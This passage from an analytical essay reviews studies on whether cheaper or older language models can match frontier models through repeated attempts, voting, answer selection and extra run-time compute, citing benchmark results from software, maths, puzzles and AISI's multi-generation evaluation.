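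The two explanations have very different consequences for retries. The table applies them to the same pair of agents, on tasks five times as long as the stronger agent's horizon. Its last row assumes that failure rates follow an exponential distribution across tasks, and that the weaker agent's rate is double the stronger's on every task.

| Assumption about the failure rate | Average success per attempt, stronger and weaker | Attempts per task to solve half the tasks, stronger and weaker |
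|---|---|---|
| Constant, and the same for all tasks | 3% and 0.1% | 22 and 710 |
| Falls within each task (Weibull, shape 0.6) | 16% and 6% | 4 and 11 |
| Constant within a task, but differs between tasks | 17% and 9% | 21 and about 620 |

The average success rates in the last row look encouraging mainly because of easy tasks. On a typical task, the weaker agent does as badly as the half-life model predicts. The half-life curve may therefore give nearly the right cost of retries even if its averages are wrong.

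Repeated runs offer some evidence on which explanation is right, because runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome when most of the variation is between tasks. Zhao used this idea to analyze METR's published runs and found no evidence that failure rates fall within a task. The method depends on several unverified assumptions, including that the opening part of a long task is as hard as the same work on its own.

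Zhao tested that assumption and found that it can fail. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, worked through a chain of simple calculations, each using the previous result. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. A second open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. So a success rate measured on short tasks may be too optimistic for the same steps within a longer task.

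### Models that see their own errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested how well models carry out long tasks when they are given the knowledge and plan they need. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested got the first step right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

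Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the model made. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they too were less accurate after one with errors.

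The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer. They were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Most current agents reason before they act, so this weakness probably matters less for the lagging models of 2026 than for those of 2025.

Parallel attempts were a poor replacement for reasoning. Gemma3-12B answered without reasoning, and the budget it would have used for reasoning went to generating more answers for a majority vote. This improved its results only slightly, and it did not match a larger model that also answered without reasoning.

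Good models also differed widely. Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could do in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. The task is artificial, and a model with a calculator would not need this skill. The task also gives no credit for correcting mistakes, which real agents can often do.

Trimming the history so that the model saw fewer of its old errors helped in this experiment, where the model needs only the current total, but it can backfire on other tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine older or smaller models on other step-by-step tasks and found that success fell faster with task length when the harness shortened the history. In another of the paper's tests, models followed a hidden chain by calling a tool at every link. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded every time on chains of four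 links, 67% of the time on eight and 27% on sixteen. If the failure rate per link had stayed constant after eight links, the success rate at sixteen would have been 45%.

### A million steps without an error

The best evidence that weak models can finish very long tasks comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes MAKER, a system built around the small model gpt-4.1-mini. MAKER solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with 20 disks has 1,048,575 moves. Leading reasoning models working alone had started to fail beyond five or six disks, which need at most 63 moves.

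MAKER gives each move to a new call of the model. The prompt contains the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the new position, which go into the prompt for the next call. The prompt leaves out the rest of the history, so old errors there can't lead the model to make new ones. For each move, MAKER collects answers until one of them is three votes ahead of every other. It throws out answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because those are more often wrong and tend to be wrong on the same moves.

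Suppose the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong answer. A vote that requires a lead of k then picks the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The small model made an error in about one of every thousand moves. At that rate, requiring a lead of three votes reduces errors to about one in a billion moves. The chance of any error in a million moves is then about 0.1%, and MAKER made none in its actual run. Without voting, the run would contain about a thousand errors. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step.

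However, the procedure was fixed in advance. The prompt supplied a correct strategy, and that strategy plus a short description of the position always determined the right move. The model never had to find a plan, learn about its surroundings, or detect that an earlier decision was bad. Meyerson and colleagues call this execution, as opposed to insight, and leave insight largely to future work. Anyone who has a procedure this exact can also have a model write it as an ordinary program, which takes a few lines of code for the Tower of Hanoi. MAKER therefore doesn't test the situation that matters most for substitution, a long task that nobody has yet broken into steps.

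Voting also breaks down on puzzles whose steps vary more in difficulty. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried the same method on Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of pieces swap places along a line. The prompt again contained the winning strategy. OpenAI's o4-mini with voting solved 76% of puzzles with 11 pieces a side (143 moves), 16% with 12 and none with 13 (195 moves). The model made almost no errors on most steps, but it was wrong more than half the time on a few, where extra votes only make the wrong answer more likely to win.

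The hard steps differed from model to model, so a mixed fleet might get past some of them. Another remedy, when the votes are split, is to have the model write out the next eight moves instead of one, which can expose a contradiction. When Pushkin and Abbé did this, o4-mini's score on the puzzle with 13 pieces a side rose from 0 to 76%.

### Whether agents notice and repair their mistakes

Outside such puzzles, one bad step rarely ruins a run. *Failure as a Process* (2026) analysed coding agents working in a terminal and found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Error messages appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones. In *LEAF* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, GPT-6 Astra repaired an error in 87% of its first-attempt successes.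 The weaker agents succeeded on only 11% of the tasks that chain several traps, even with three attempts.

A weak but persistent agent can get past errors that produce a message. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival game for agents, most agents eventually got past explicit errors, though the weaker ones often did so by brute force. Mimo-v2.6-pro ran into 468 rejections before 7 of its building commands succeeded. This is wasteful, but it works if attempts are cheap and nobody is watching. The agents had more trouble with long preparations in which they got no error message when something was missing.

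In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often models recover from silent errors. They collected 619 failed runs of desktop tasks from six models and located the decisive mistake in each. Then they restored the computer to its state at the mistake, or up to 25 steps later, and let the same model continue without a hint. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered 24% of the time, GPT 5.5 22% and Kimi K3 12%. Three smaller open-weight models recovered less than 5% of the time.

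The mistakes typically stayed hidden for 17 steps, and 60% became apparent only at the end. When the agents took more than 25 steps after a mistake, none recovered. By then, the harness, which kept only 20 screenshots, had dropped the one showing the mistake. Each model had to recover from its own failures, so the stronger models may have faced harder ones, and the true gap between stronger and weaker models could be wider than measured.

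Training can remove part of this weakness. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the small Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on examples of recovery, after which it rescued 14.9% of Kimi K3's failed runs, more than Kimi K3 itself did. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power could do something similar. *SecondChance* (2026) also suggests that recovery doesn't depend on model size alone. When agents received a repair plan, Gemma-4-31B recovered completely more often than the much larger Qwen3-235B. Complete recoveries were rare for every model, though, and without a plan no model's rate exceeded 21% in any of the three test environments. Agents can also finish a task without fixing the original error, as happened in 40 of 84 successful runs in one environment.

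Undoing a mistake is often not enough to recover from it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original fault typically occurred in the first fifth of the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Restoring the agents' own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again.

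### Whether more time helps

A fleet of agents that runs for weeks has more chances both to fix its mistakes and to drift from its goal. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a simulated vending-machine business in which runs exceed 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear link to the model's context window filling up. If something detects the breakdown, a user with several agents can at least abandon that run.

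On tasks with a score to improve, extra time helps some agents and does little for others. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), agents try to improve small models by training them. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped gaining after about 5 hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving for up to 10 hours. Many runs of the weaker Qwen3 Max ended within three hours without a usable result, so more time would not have helped them. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) found that extending a session from 6 to 12 hours raised the average score on one task from 52.0 to 52.7. Running two separate 6-hour agents and keeping the better result worked better.

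*Infrathon* (2026) suggests the opposite, at least for the strongest agent. Agents tried to make AI software run faster, and each had the same number of GPU-hours for one long run, two half-length runs or four quarter-length runs. GPT-6 Astra did better with the single long run on all six tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 did better with shorter runs on three of them. Across the full set of 25 tasks, a Qwen model had a median improvement of 10.8% in the second half of its runs, compared with about 2.4% for the other two. So a weaker agent doesn't necessarily drift when it has a score to guide it, and it may make its gains later.

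*Into the Unknown* (2026) compared nine agents on open research problems and found no evidence that longer runs produced better submissions. DeepSeek V4 Pro ran the longest but did not produce the strongest work. Each agent ran for as long as it happened to take, so the comparison can't show how DeepSeek V4 Pro would have done with less time.

*EdgeBench* (2026) followed five models through 12-hour runs and offers a likely reason for the mixed results. Stronger agents built a working version early, saved the best version so far, and reversed changes that lowered the score. Weaker agents more often trusted their own rough checks, mixed unrelated changes, or kept exploring a direction after feedback had ruled it out. A harness can save the best version and undo bad changes automatically, but the model still has to choose a better direction.

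## Experiments that give weaker models many attempts

In 2024, the best single-attempt system solved 43% of SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues that each need a change to only one file. It combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading models then. The open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% in one attempt. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave it 250 attempts at every issue, and it solved 56% of the issues at least once.

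The 56% is coverage. The benchmark's own tests picked out the correct attempts, and a developer with a new bug doesn't have those tests.

Even when measured as coverage, the gain is much smaller than the retry formula predicts. If all the issues had been equally hard for the model, coverage would have reached 58% after five attempts. It was only 56% after 250, because there were many issues the model almost never solved.

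A few attempts were still a bargain. Brown and colleagues compared five DeepSeek attempts per issue with one attempt by each of two stronger models, all in the same harness:

| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved at least once | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

The DeepSeek row again shows coverage, while the other two rows are based on answers a user would get. The harness also limited the stronger models' scores, since the best system at the time used the same two models and solved 43%.

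The benefit of retries varied widely among other models. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, 10,000 attempts per problem raised the share of problems solved by the small model Gemma-2B from 0.02% to 7.1%. Eight models from the older Pythia family solved none with the same number of attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models were trained on too little code.

On maths problems, where no program checked the answers, extra attempts produced correct answers that voting and trained scoring models mostly failed to select. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, from 82.9% to 98.4%. The share answered correctly using the best selection method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

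### How much selection loses

Several of the same researchers then built a system that had to choose a patch without seeing the benchmark's tests (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, *CodeMonkeys*, 2025). They ran it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that human reviewers had judged solvable. For each issue, the system wrote ten patches, each with its own test script, and revised them based on the results of running the code.

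At least one of the ten patches was correct on 69.8% of the issues. Picking a patch at random would have solved 45.8%. The system ran all ten test scripts on all ten patches, kept the three patches that passed the most, and had a model write further tests to tell those three apart. This selection method solved 57.4%, about halfway between a random choice and a perfect one.

Selection accounted for only 6% of the $2,292 bill, so the loss wasn't due to lack of money. The same model wrote both the patches and the test scripts, and a model that misunderstands an issue can easily write a test that accepts the resulting mistake.

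*CodeMonkeys* used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a strong model, to write the patches, so it tests selection among attempts rather than whether a weak model can replace a strong one. It also shows that strong models gain from retries. Its selection method scored almost 12 points higher than picking a patch at random.

### A small model that caught up with larger ones

The best recent result in favor of substitution comes from Sunkaraneni and colleagues, who tested their theory of selection on SWE-bench Verified. They ran GPT-5.4 nano, a small closed model from OpenAI, as an agent eight times on each issue, and each run produced one patch.

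The same small model then acted as critic and judge, in a milder version of the selection procedure from the paper's theory. As critic, it voted five times on each patch, and the system dropped only the patches it never rated plausible. As judge, it made each comparison between two patches twice, with their order swapped, and a patch scored a win only if it won both times.

The table shows the results next to the single-attempt scores of the stronger models that Sunkaraneni and colleagues plot for comparison.

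| System | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, one attempt | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, one attempt | 73.0% |
| **GPT-5.4 nano, eight attempts, own selection** | **76.4%** |
| Gemini 3 Pro, one attempt | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking, one attempt | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4, one attempt | 78.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, eight attempts, perfect selection | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one attempt | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.5, one attempt | 82.6% |

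So a cheap model with eight attempts matched two models that had recently been at the frontier, and it chose its answer without outside help. The 9-point gain may be slightly overstated. The eight runs averaged 68.4%, and the plot shows 69.8% for a single attempt. Using either figure as the baseline would make the gain 7 or 8 points.

Doubling the number of attempts from eight to sixteen raised coverage only from 79.0% to 79.2%, or one more issue out of 500. With eight attempts, 105 issues had no correct patch, while only 13 had a correct patch that wasn't selected. Even with perfect selection, GPT-5.4 nano with sixteen attempts would solve fewer issues than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 with one.

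More judging didn't help either, presumably because the judge made the same mistakes each time. A simpler version without critics solved 75.5% of the issues with one vote per pair of patches, 76.2% with three votes, and 75.9% with fifteen.

The benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, is public and makes models look close together. Eight attempts closed a 9-point gap on it, but that is poor evidence that they could close the much wider gaps CAISI found on its private PortBench.

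### Open-weight models are worse at choosing

GPT-5.4 nano is not open-weight, and the open-weight models in the same study did worse. Sunkaraneni and colleagues gave each of four models eight attempts per issue and selected patches with the same simplified procedure, which compared them in pairs without critics.

| Model | One attempt, average | Coverage with eight | After selection | Share of possible gain |
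|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.4% | 79.0% | 75.7% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.4% | 79.2% | 72.3% | 46% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8% | 76.6% | 67.1% | 58% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 74.8% | 61.0% | 27% |

The last column shows how much of the gap between the average attempt and perfect selection the system closed. Qwen3.6-27B produced at least one correct patch among its eight as often as GPT-5.4 nano did, but the system selected a correct one less often.

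Qwen3.6-27B recovered even less of the possible gain when it judged its own patches: 24% when it had only the patches, and 40% when it could also read the repository. The 24% corresponds to about 69.5% of issues solved, only 3 points better than a random pick. It was nearly useless as a critic, accepting 94% of the correct patches but rejecting only 4% of the wrong ones. When it did pick one patch in a pair over the other, it was right 56% of the time, or 63% with access to the repository.

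For Gemma-4-31B, the selection procedure did worse than taking the shortest patch, which would have solved 62.8%. But on the patches from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, taking the shortest solved only 29.4%, far below the 53.8% expected from a random pick, so that rule isn't a safe substitute.

Results on other tasks depended on what the verifier could check:

- In Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's first plan worked 59.5% of the time. With five plans and an ordinary program to check them, it solved 99.0%. Model judges did equally well but used several times as many tokens.
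- On hard formal maths problems, a small proof-writing model succeeded 19.5% of the time with one attempt. Model judges choosing among five attempts raised this to 25.0%. The experiment withheld the proof checker's verdicts, which would have raised it to 32.3%.
- In CommonGen, where the text must cover a required set of concepts, pairwise judging lowered the success rate from 80.5% to 73.0%. The judges preferred texts that left out some of the concepts.

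Retries should therefore help lagging models much more when a reliable program checks their work than when the models judge it themselves. Using a program also avoids the compute needed for the models' judging.

### One long attempt or many short ones

A user with a fixed budget must also decide how to divide it. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, compared three ways of spending up to $2 per problem on 216 competitive programming problems from Codeforces. The first was to ask the model repeatedly for a complete solution, starting afresh each time. The second was to run one agent that could write, run and debug code in a terminal. The third was to split the money equally among three such agents.

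Independent attempts solved more problems for the same money with every model tested, in both easy and hard contests. They also solved more with the same number of model calls. All the problems came out after the models did, so the models could not have memorised the solutions.

The agents often got stuck on an algorithm that was too slow, and some kept making small changes to an approach that could not work. Starting over abandons a bad approach at no extra cost. Calls also become more expensive as a run goes on, because the model has to process a longer history each time. On one problem that Dong and Shigida studied closely, the agent's cost grew almost with the square of the number of calls.

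These were self-contained puzzles, and the website's judge reported whether a solution was correct. Fixing a bug in a large codebase takes exploration, which a single call can't do. Ehrlich and colleagues found that on this kind of work, after the first few rounds of revision, spending the same money on more patches or on more revisions per patch gave similar coverage. Using more revisions per patch made selection easier because there were fewer finished patches to choose from.

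Dong and Shigida used the same model on both sides of each comparison, so their result is about how to run a fleet. It supports using many short attempts when a task is small and the checking is reliable, but it doesn't show that the cheaper of two models would do better.

### Lucky guesses

Some of the largest gains from retries require no problem-solving ability. Brown and colleagues reported that Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of a set of 128 maths problems in one attempt and 57% in 10,000 attempts. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) tried the same problems without a model, by guessing the most common answers in the benchmark's training data in order, whatever the question. With 1,000 guesses per problem, they found the correct answer to 73% of the problems.

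Every Pythia model did worse than this. Yona and colleagues also read ten Pythia-12B solutions that reached the right answer, and the reasoning was wrong in nine.

Stronger models beat guessing, but most of their advantage came from the first few attempts. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 97% coverage with 1,000 attempts, compared with 91% for ten attempts followed by 990 guesses. On factual questions with few plausible answers, guessing eventually did better than sampling from the models.

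Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 98% coverage on the same maths problems probably includes lucky guesses too. Some of the problems it answered correctly only once in thousands of attempts may be blind spots after all, meaning the model never found a valid solution.

This objection applies to questions with short answers. Trying the thousand most popular patches won't fix a new bug, and a proof checker rejects a correct final line if the steps before it are invalid. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the results on SWE-bench and formal proofs, although weak tests can similarly accept wrong programs.

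### Adding different models

All copies of a model have the same weaknesses, so one remedy is to mix models. Ehrlich and colleagues tried something similar by pooling one patch from each of five systems, their own and the top four on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. At least one of the five patches was correct for 80.8% of the problems, while the best system alone solved 62.8%.

The five systems still failed together on 96 of the 500 issues. Given their individual scores, they would have failed together on about 5 if their failures were independent. Much of the overlap is because some issues are hard for every system, and some of the systems may have used the same underlying model.

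Selection again lost most of the possible gain. Ehrlich and colleagues' selector solved 66.2% of the problems when choosing from the pooled patches, compared with 60.9% for a random pick. That is about a quarter of the gain that perfect selection would have given, down from half when all the patches came from their own system.

Mixing models has worked better on questions with short answers. In *Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?*, Chen, Xun and colleagues (2026) asked one model the same question several times. If its answers all agreed, they accepted the answer. Otherwise, they asked a second model and took a weighted vote. This works because, in their data, consistent answers were usually right, while inconsistent ones were a sign that the model couldn't answer reliably.

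On the maths benchmark MathBench, a budget of 16 attempts split between Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini gave 79.7% accuracy. Voting among 16 answers from one model gave 75.3% for Gemini and 72.7% for GPT-4o mini. Two small open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, reached 75% with 48 attempts between them, while Gemma-2-9B alone reached 73.7% with 512 attempts.

Such a vote can't catch a wrong answer that both models share, because it looks the same as agreement on a right one. Kim and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that more accurate models share more of their wrong answers, so a mix of today's models may gain less from voting than the 2024 models that Chen and colleagues used.

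### When the stronger model may retry too

Most of these comparisons give the weak model many attempts and the strong model one. That is fair for a user who can't get more attempts from the strong model, or who wants to know what a fleet of weak models can achieve regardless of cost. But it doesn't fairly compare what two users with the same budget can do, one with each model.

At the prices Brown and colleagues paid, the 250 DeepSeek attempts cost $1.80 per issue. The same money would have bought about 14 attempts by GPT-4o or 10 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and either model's coverage would surely have been higher with that many attempts than with one.

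Dong and Shigida give a simple rule for deciding which model to retry. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a budget of C buys C/c attempts, and the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^(C/c). The best model for the task is the one with the highest value of

−ln(1 − p) / c

This expression doesn't include the budget, so on a single task, the model that does better when both users have one dollar also does better when both have a hundred. This holds as long as the budget covers many attempts and a verifier can recognise success.

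Suppose a frontier attempt costs ten times as much as a lagging one. On a task that the frontier model solves half the time, the lagging model is the better buy if at least 6.7% of its attempts succeed. On a task that the frontier model solves 90% of the time, the lagging model needs a 21% success rate. A lower price doesn't help on tasks that the lagging model can never solve.

A real workload contains different kinds of tasks, and which model does better can change from one benchmark to another. Brown and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which is roughly nine times larger, giving both the same amount of computing for repeated attempts. The small model had higher coverage on two sets of maths questions and on formal proofs, but the large one was almost always better on competitive programming.

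Lucky guesses may have helped the small model on the maths questions, which have short answers. Setting those questions aside, the small model did better on proofs and the large model did better on programs.

Within a model family, the weaker model also needed roughly the same multiple of the stronger model's attempts to match its coverage at different levels of coverage. When that multiple is smaller than the ratio of the stronger model's price to the weaker model's, the weaker model is cheaper even if both can retry.

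Sunkaraneni and colleagues gave four models eight attempts each. With one attempt, the best and worst models were 14.6 points apart. With eight, their coverage differed by only 4.4 points, so retries removed most of the difference in what the models could produce. After selection, however, the gap was back to 14.7 points.

None of those four was a frontier model, but *CWE-bench*, which gave every model four attempts, showed a similar pattern with GPT-6 Astra. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matched GPT-6 Astra's coverage but still did worse for a user who can't tell which repair worked.

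## Tests that give older and newer models the same budget

Someone with a lagging model can try to make up for it by paying for more run-time computing on each task. How much more they need depends on how much run-time computing it takes to replace a given amount of training computing, which the developer does only once. Researchers first measured this tradeoff on a board game and later estimated it for language models.

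### Exchange rates between training and run-time computing

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a game-playing program, on the strategy game Hex. AlphaZero searches possible continuations before each move, and the user can set the size of that search. On a nine-by-nine board, ten times more training improved play about as much as 15 times more searching.

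Epoch AI's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023) extended the idea to language models. It estimates that most language tasks need 10 to 100 times more run-time computing to make up for ten times less training. Run-time computing can replace much more training when a program can check answers with little computing, as with coding problems and formal proofs, because a model can then make a huge number of attempts. But each tenfold cut in training still requires about the same proportional increase in run-time computing.

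Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used roughly 100 times more training compute than GPT-3. For a model one such generation behind to catch up, it estimates, takes 100 to 1,000 times more compute per task, and this works only if the task involves step-by-step reasoning, splits into easier parts or has answers that are easy to check.

A newer estimate is at the low end of this range. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, grouped published results by the compute used to train each model. The best models in one group needed about 111,000 tokens to score 70% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla reports this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14.

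| Source | Task | Reduction in training | Extra run-time computing needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Hex | 10 times | 15 times |
| Epoch AI | Most language tasks | 10 times | 10–100 times |
| Epoch AI | Step-by-step reasoning, or tasks that split into parts | 100 times | 100–1,000 times |
| Epoch AI | Answers that are cheap to check | 1,000–10,000 times | 100,000–1,000,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla | GPQA Diamond | 10 times | 14 times (in tokens) |

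The rate also depends on how hard the task is for the weaker model. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times larger on 500 competition maths problems. They sorted the problems into five levels by how often the smaller model solved them. The larger model answered once, while the smaller one could make many attempts or revise its answers, and a trained scoring model chose among them. The smaller model often did better on easy and medium problems, but extra computing barely helped it on the hardest fifth.

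The result also depended on how training was counted. Snell and colleagues gave both sides the same total computing, including training, so the smaller model could use the computing it saved in training at run time. This saving is large relative to run-time computing when the models produce few tokens over their lifetimes compared with the number in their training data. The smaller model could use about 260 times its default run-time computing in the most generous case and about 16 times in the least generous.

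Someone who downloads an open-weight model hasn't paid to train it, so they have no such saving to spend. If they match only the cost of running the larger model, the multiple is about 14, which is close to the least generous case. In that case, the smaller model kept its advantage on easy problems, but the larger one did better on harder ones.

Later work got much better results from small models. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with one billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on the MATH-500 problems, and that a seven-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500 and a harder set, AIME24. It also found that the best way to use the extra computing depended on the scoring model, so the gains don't come from the small model alone. The problems also have short answers, which makes them unusually well suited to repeated attempts.

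Even at a good exchange rate, extra run-time computing can replace training only up to a point. Epoch AI's *How Persistent Is the Inference Cost Burden?* notes that more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, has let models do tasks that no amount of run-time computing had made possible before, including many of METR's tasks. Estimates of the exchange rate also measure only differences in the amount of training, while a lagging model may use older data and methods as well. Running models from different dates on the same tasks with the same budgets measures the lag more directly.

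### Three generations on the same tasks

The largest such test comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026.

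All six models worked on five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench: 86 tasks in a command-line terminal.
- SWE-Bench Pro: 100 changes to real software projects.
- FrontierMath: 12 expert-level maths problems.
- Humanity's Last Exam: 100 expert questions from many subjects.
- HealthBench Hard: 100 medical conversations, scored against lists of criteria that doctors wrote.

McFadyen and colleagues added earlier AISI results on 71 short hacking exercises and on The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated network intrusion. Those results covered a partly different set of models, which brought the total number of models to 12.

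The budgets ranged from 5 million tokens per run on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones. When a run's history grew past 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the older part with the model's own summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but the run ended early if the model kept submitting the same one.

On the five main benchmarks, each model had five runs per task with feedback on whether each submission was correct and five without. A run counted as a success if any submission was correct, even if neither the model nor a user could have known which one, so the scores without feedback are a form of coverage. Counting only the last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a correct patch tended to keep it.

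The table shows the average gain, in points, from raising the budget above the largest that evaluators typically use. The last column shows how much the models gained by submitting more than one answer.

| Benchmark | Budgets compared, in tokens | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from further submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million and 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million and 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
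| FrontierMath | 1 million and 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 and 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 and 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

Extra attempts can help with software work, even though the larger budget added almost nothing on SWE-Bench Pro. Models gained 14 points there by resubmitting, nearly all of it within three or four submissions. After that, they mostly stopped producing new answers. Without feedback, 92% of runs ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and only 8% used up the budget. The budget increase was also small. The larger budget was less than twice the smaller one, which was already generous, while on FrontierMath it was ten times larger.

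Feedback on whether each answer was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16 points with feedback and 13 without it. A fleet of agents with good tests can get the larger gain on software, but new expert questions have no answer key to provide that feedback.

### Reach, efficiency and reliability

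A newer model can score higher for several reasons. McFadyen and colleagues divide the improvement into three parts:

- **Reach** is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs. Requiring two successes guards against lucky ones.
- **Efficiency** is how many tokens the model writes before it solves a task within its reach.
- **Reliability** is the share of runs that succeed on those tasks.

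The table shows how each changed from the oldest to the newest model on every benchmark, according to the study's fitted trends for a task of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises | +49 points | +22 points | 75% fewer |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | 33% fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | 19% fewer |
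| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | No clear change |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | No clear change |
| HealthBench Hard | +10 points | No clear change | 49% fewer |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks and reliability on five. The gains in reach were largest on harder tasks in the hacking exercises, TerminalBench and FrontierMath. Efficiency improved on four benchmarks, but the gains were modest except on the hacking exercises and HealthBench Hard. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that most of the progress came from reach and reliability.

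A fleet of older models can make up for some of this progress more easily than the rest. If the older model only needs more tokens, a low price per token may cover the difference. If it is less reliable, retries help, provided a verifier can recognise a success. The main obstacle is tasks the older model cannot do at all.

But a model may sometimes solve tasks that the study counts as beyond its reach. Suppose it has a 5% chance of solving a task in each run. In ten runs it would succeed at least twice only about 9% of the time, so the study would usually count the task as out of reach. In a hundred runs it would almost certainly succeed at least once. Some of the measured growth in reach therefore comes from newer models being more reliable on very hard tasks, which a large enough fleet of older models could offset. Five or ten runs per task are too few to tell how much.

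### Whether more computing widens the gap

Newer models also tended to gain more from the same increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much each model's score rose with each tenfold increase in tokens, once the model had begun to solve tasks. They then compared the models' ranking on this measure with their order of release, using a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

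On the hacking exercises, the match was 0.94 across ten models, so larger budgets clearly widened the gap there. The match was 0.60 on TerminalBench and FrontierMath, and 0.20 or less on the other three tests. With only six models, 0.60 is suggestive at best, because a match at least that strong, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in seven.

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving with larger budgets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also levelled off on The Last Ones, apparently because it couldn't do the remaining steps.

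A comparison at one small budget can therefore make an older model look closer to the frontier than it is. METR (2026) similarly says that one score per agent at a fixed level of spending is enough if the scores soon level off, but less useful if they are still rising.

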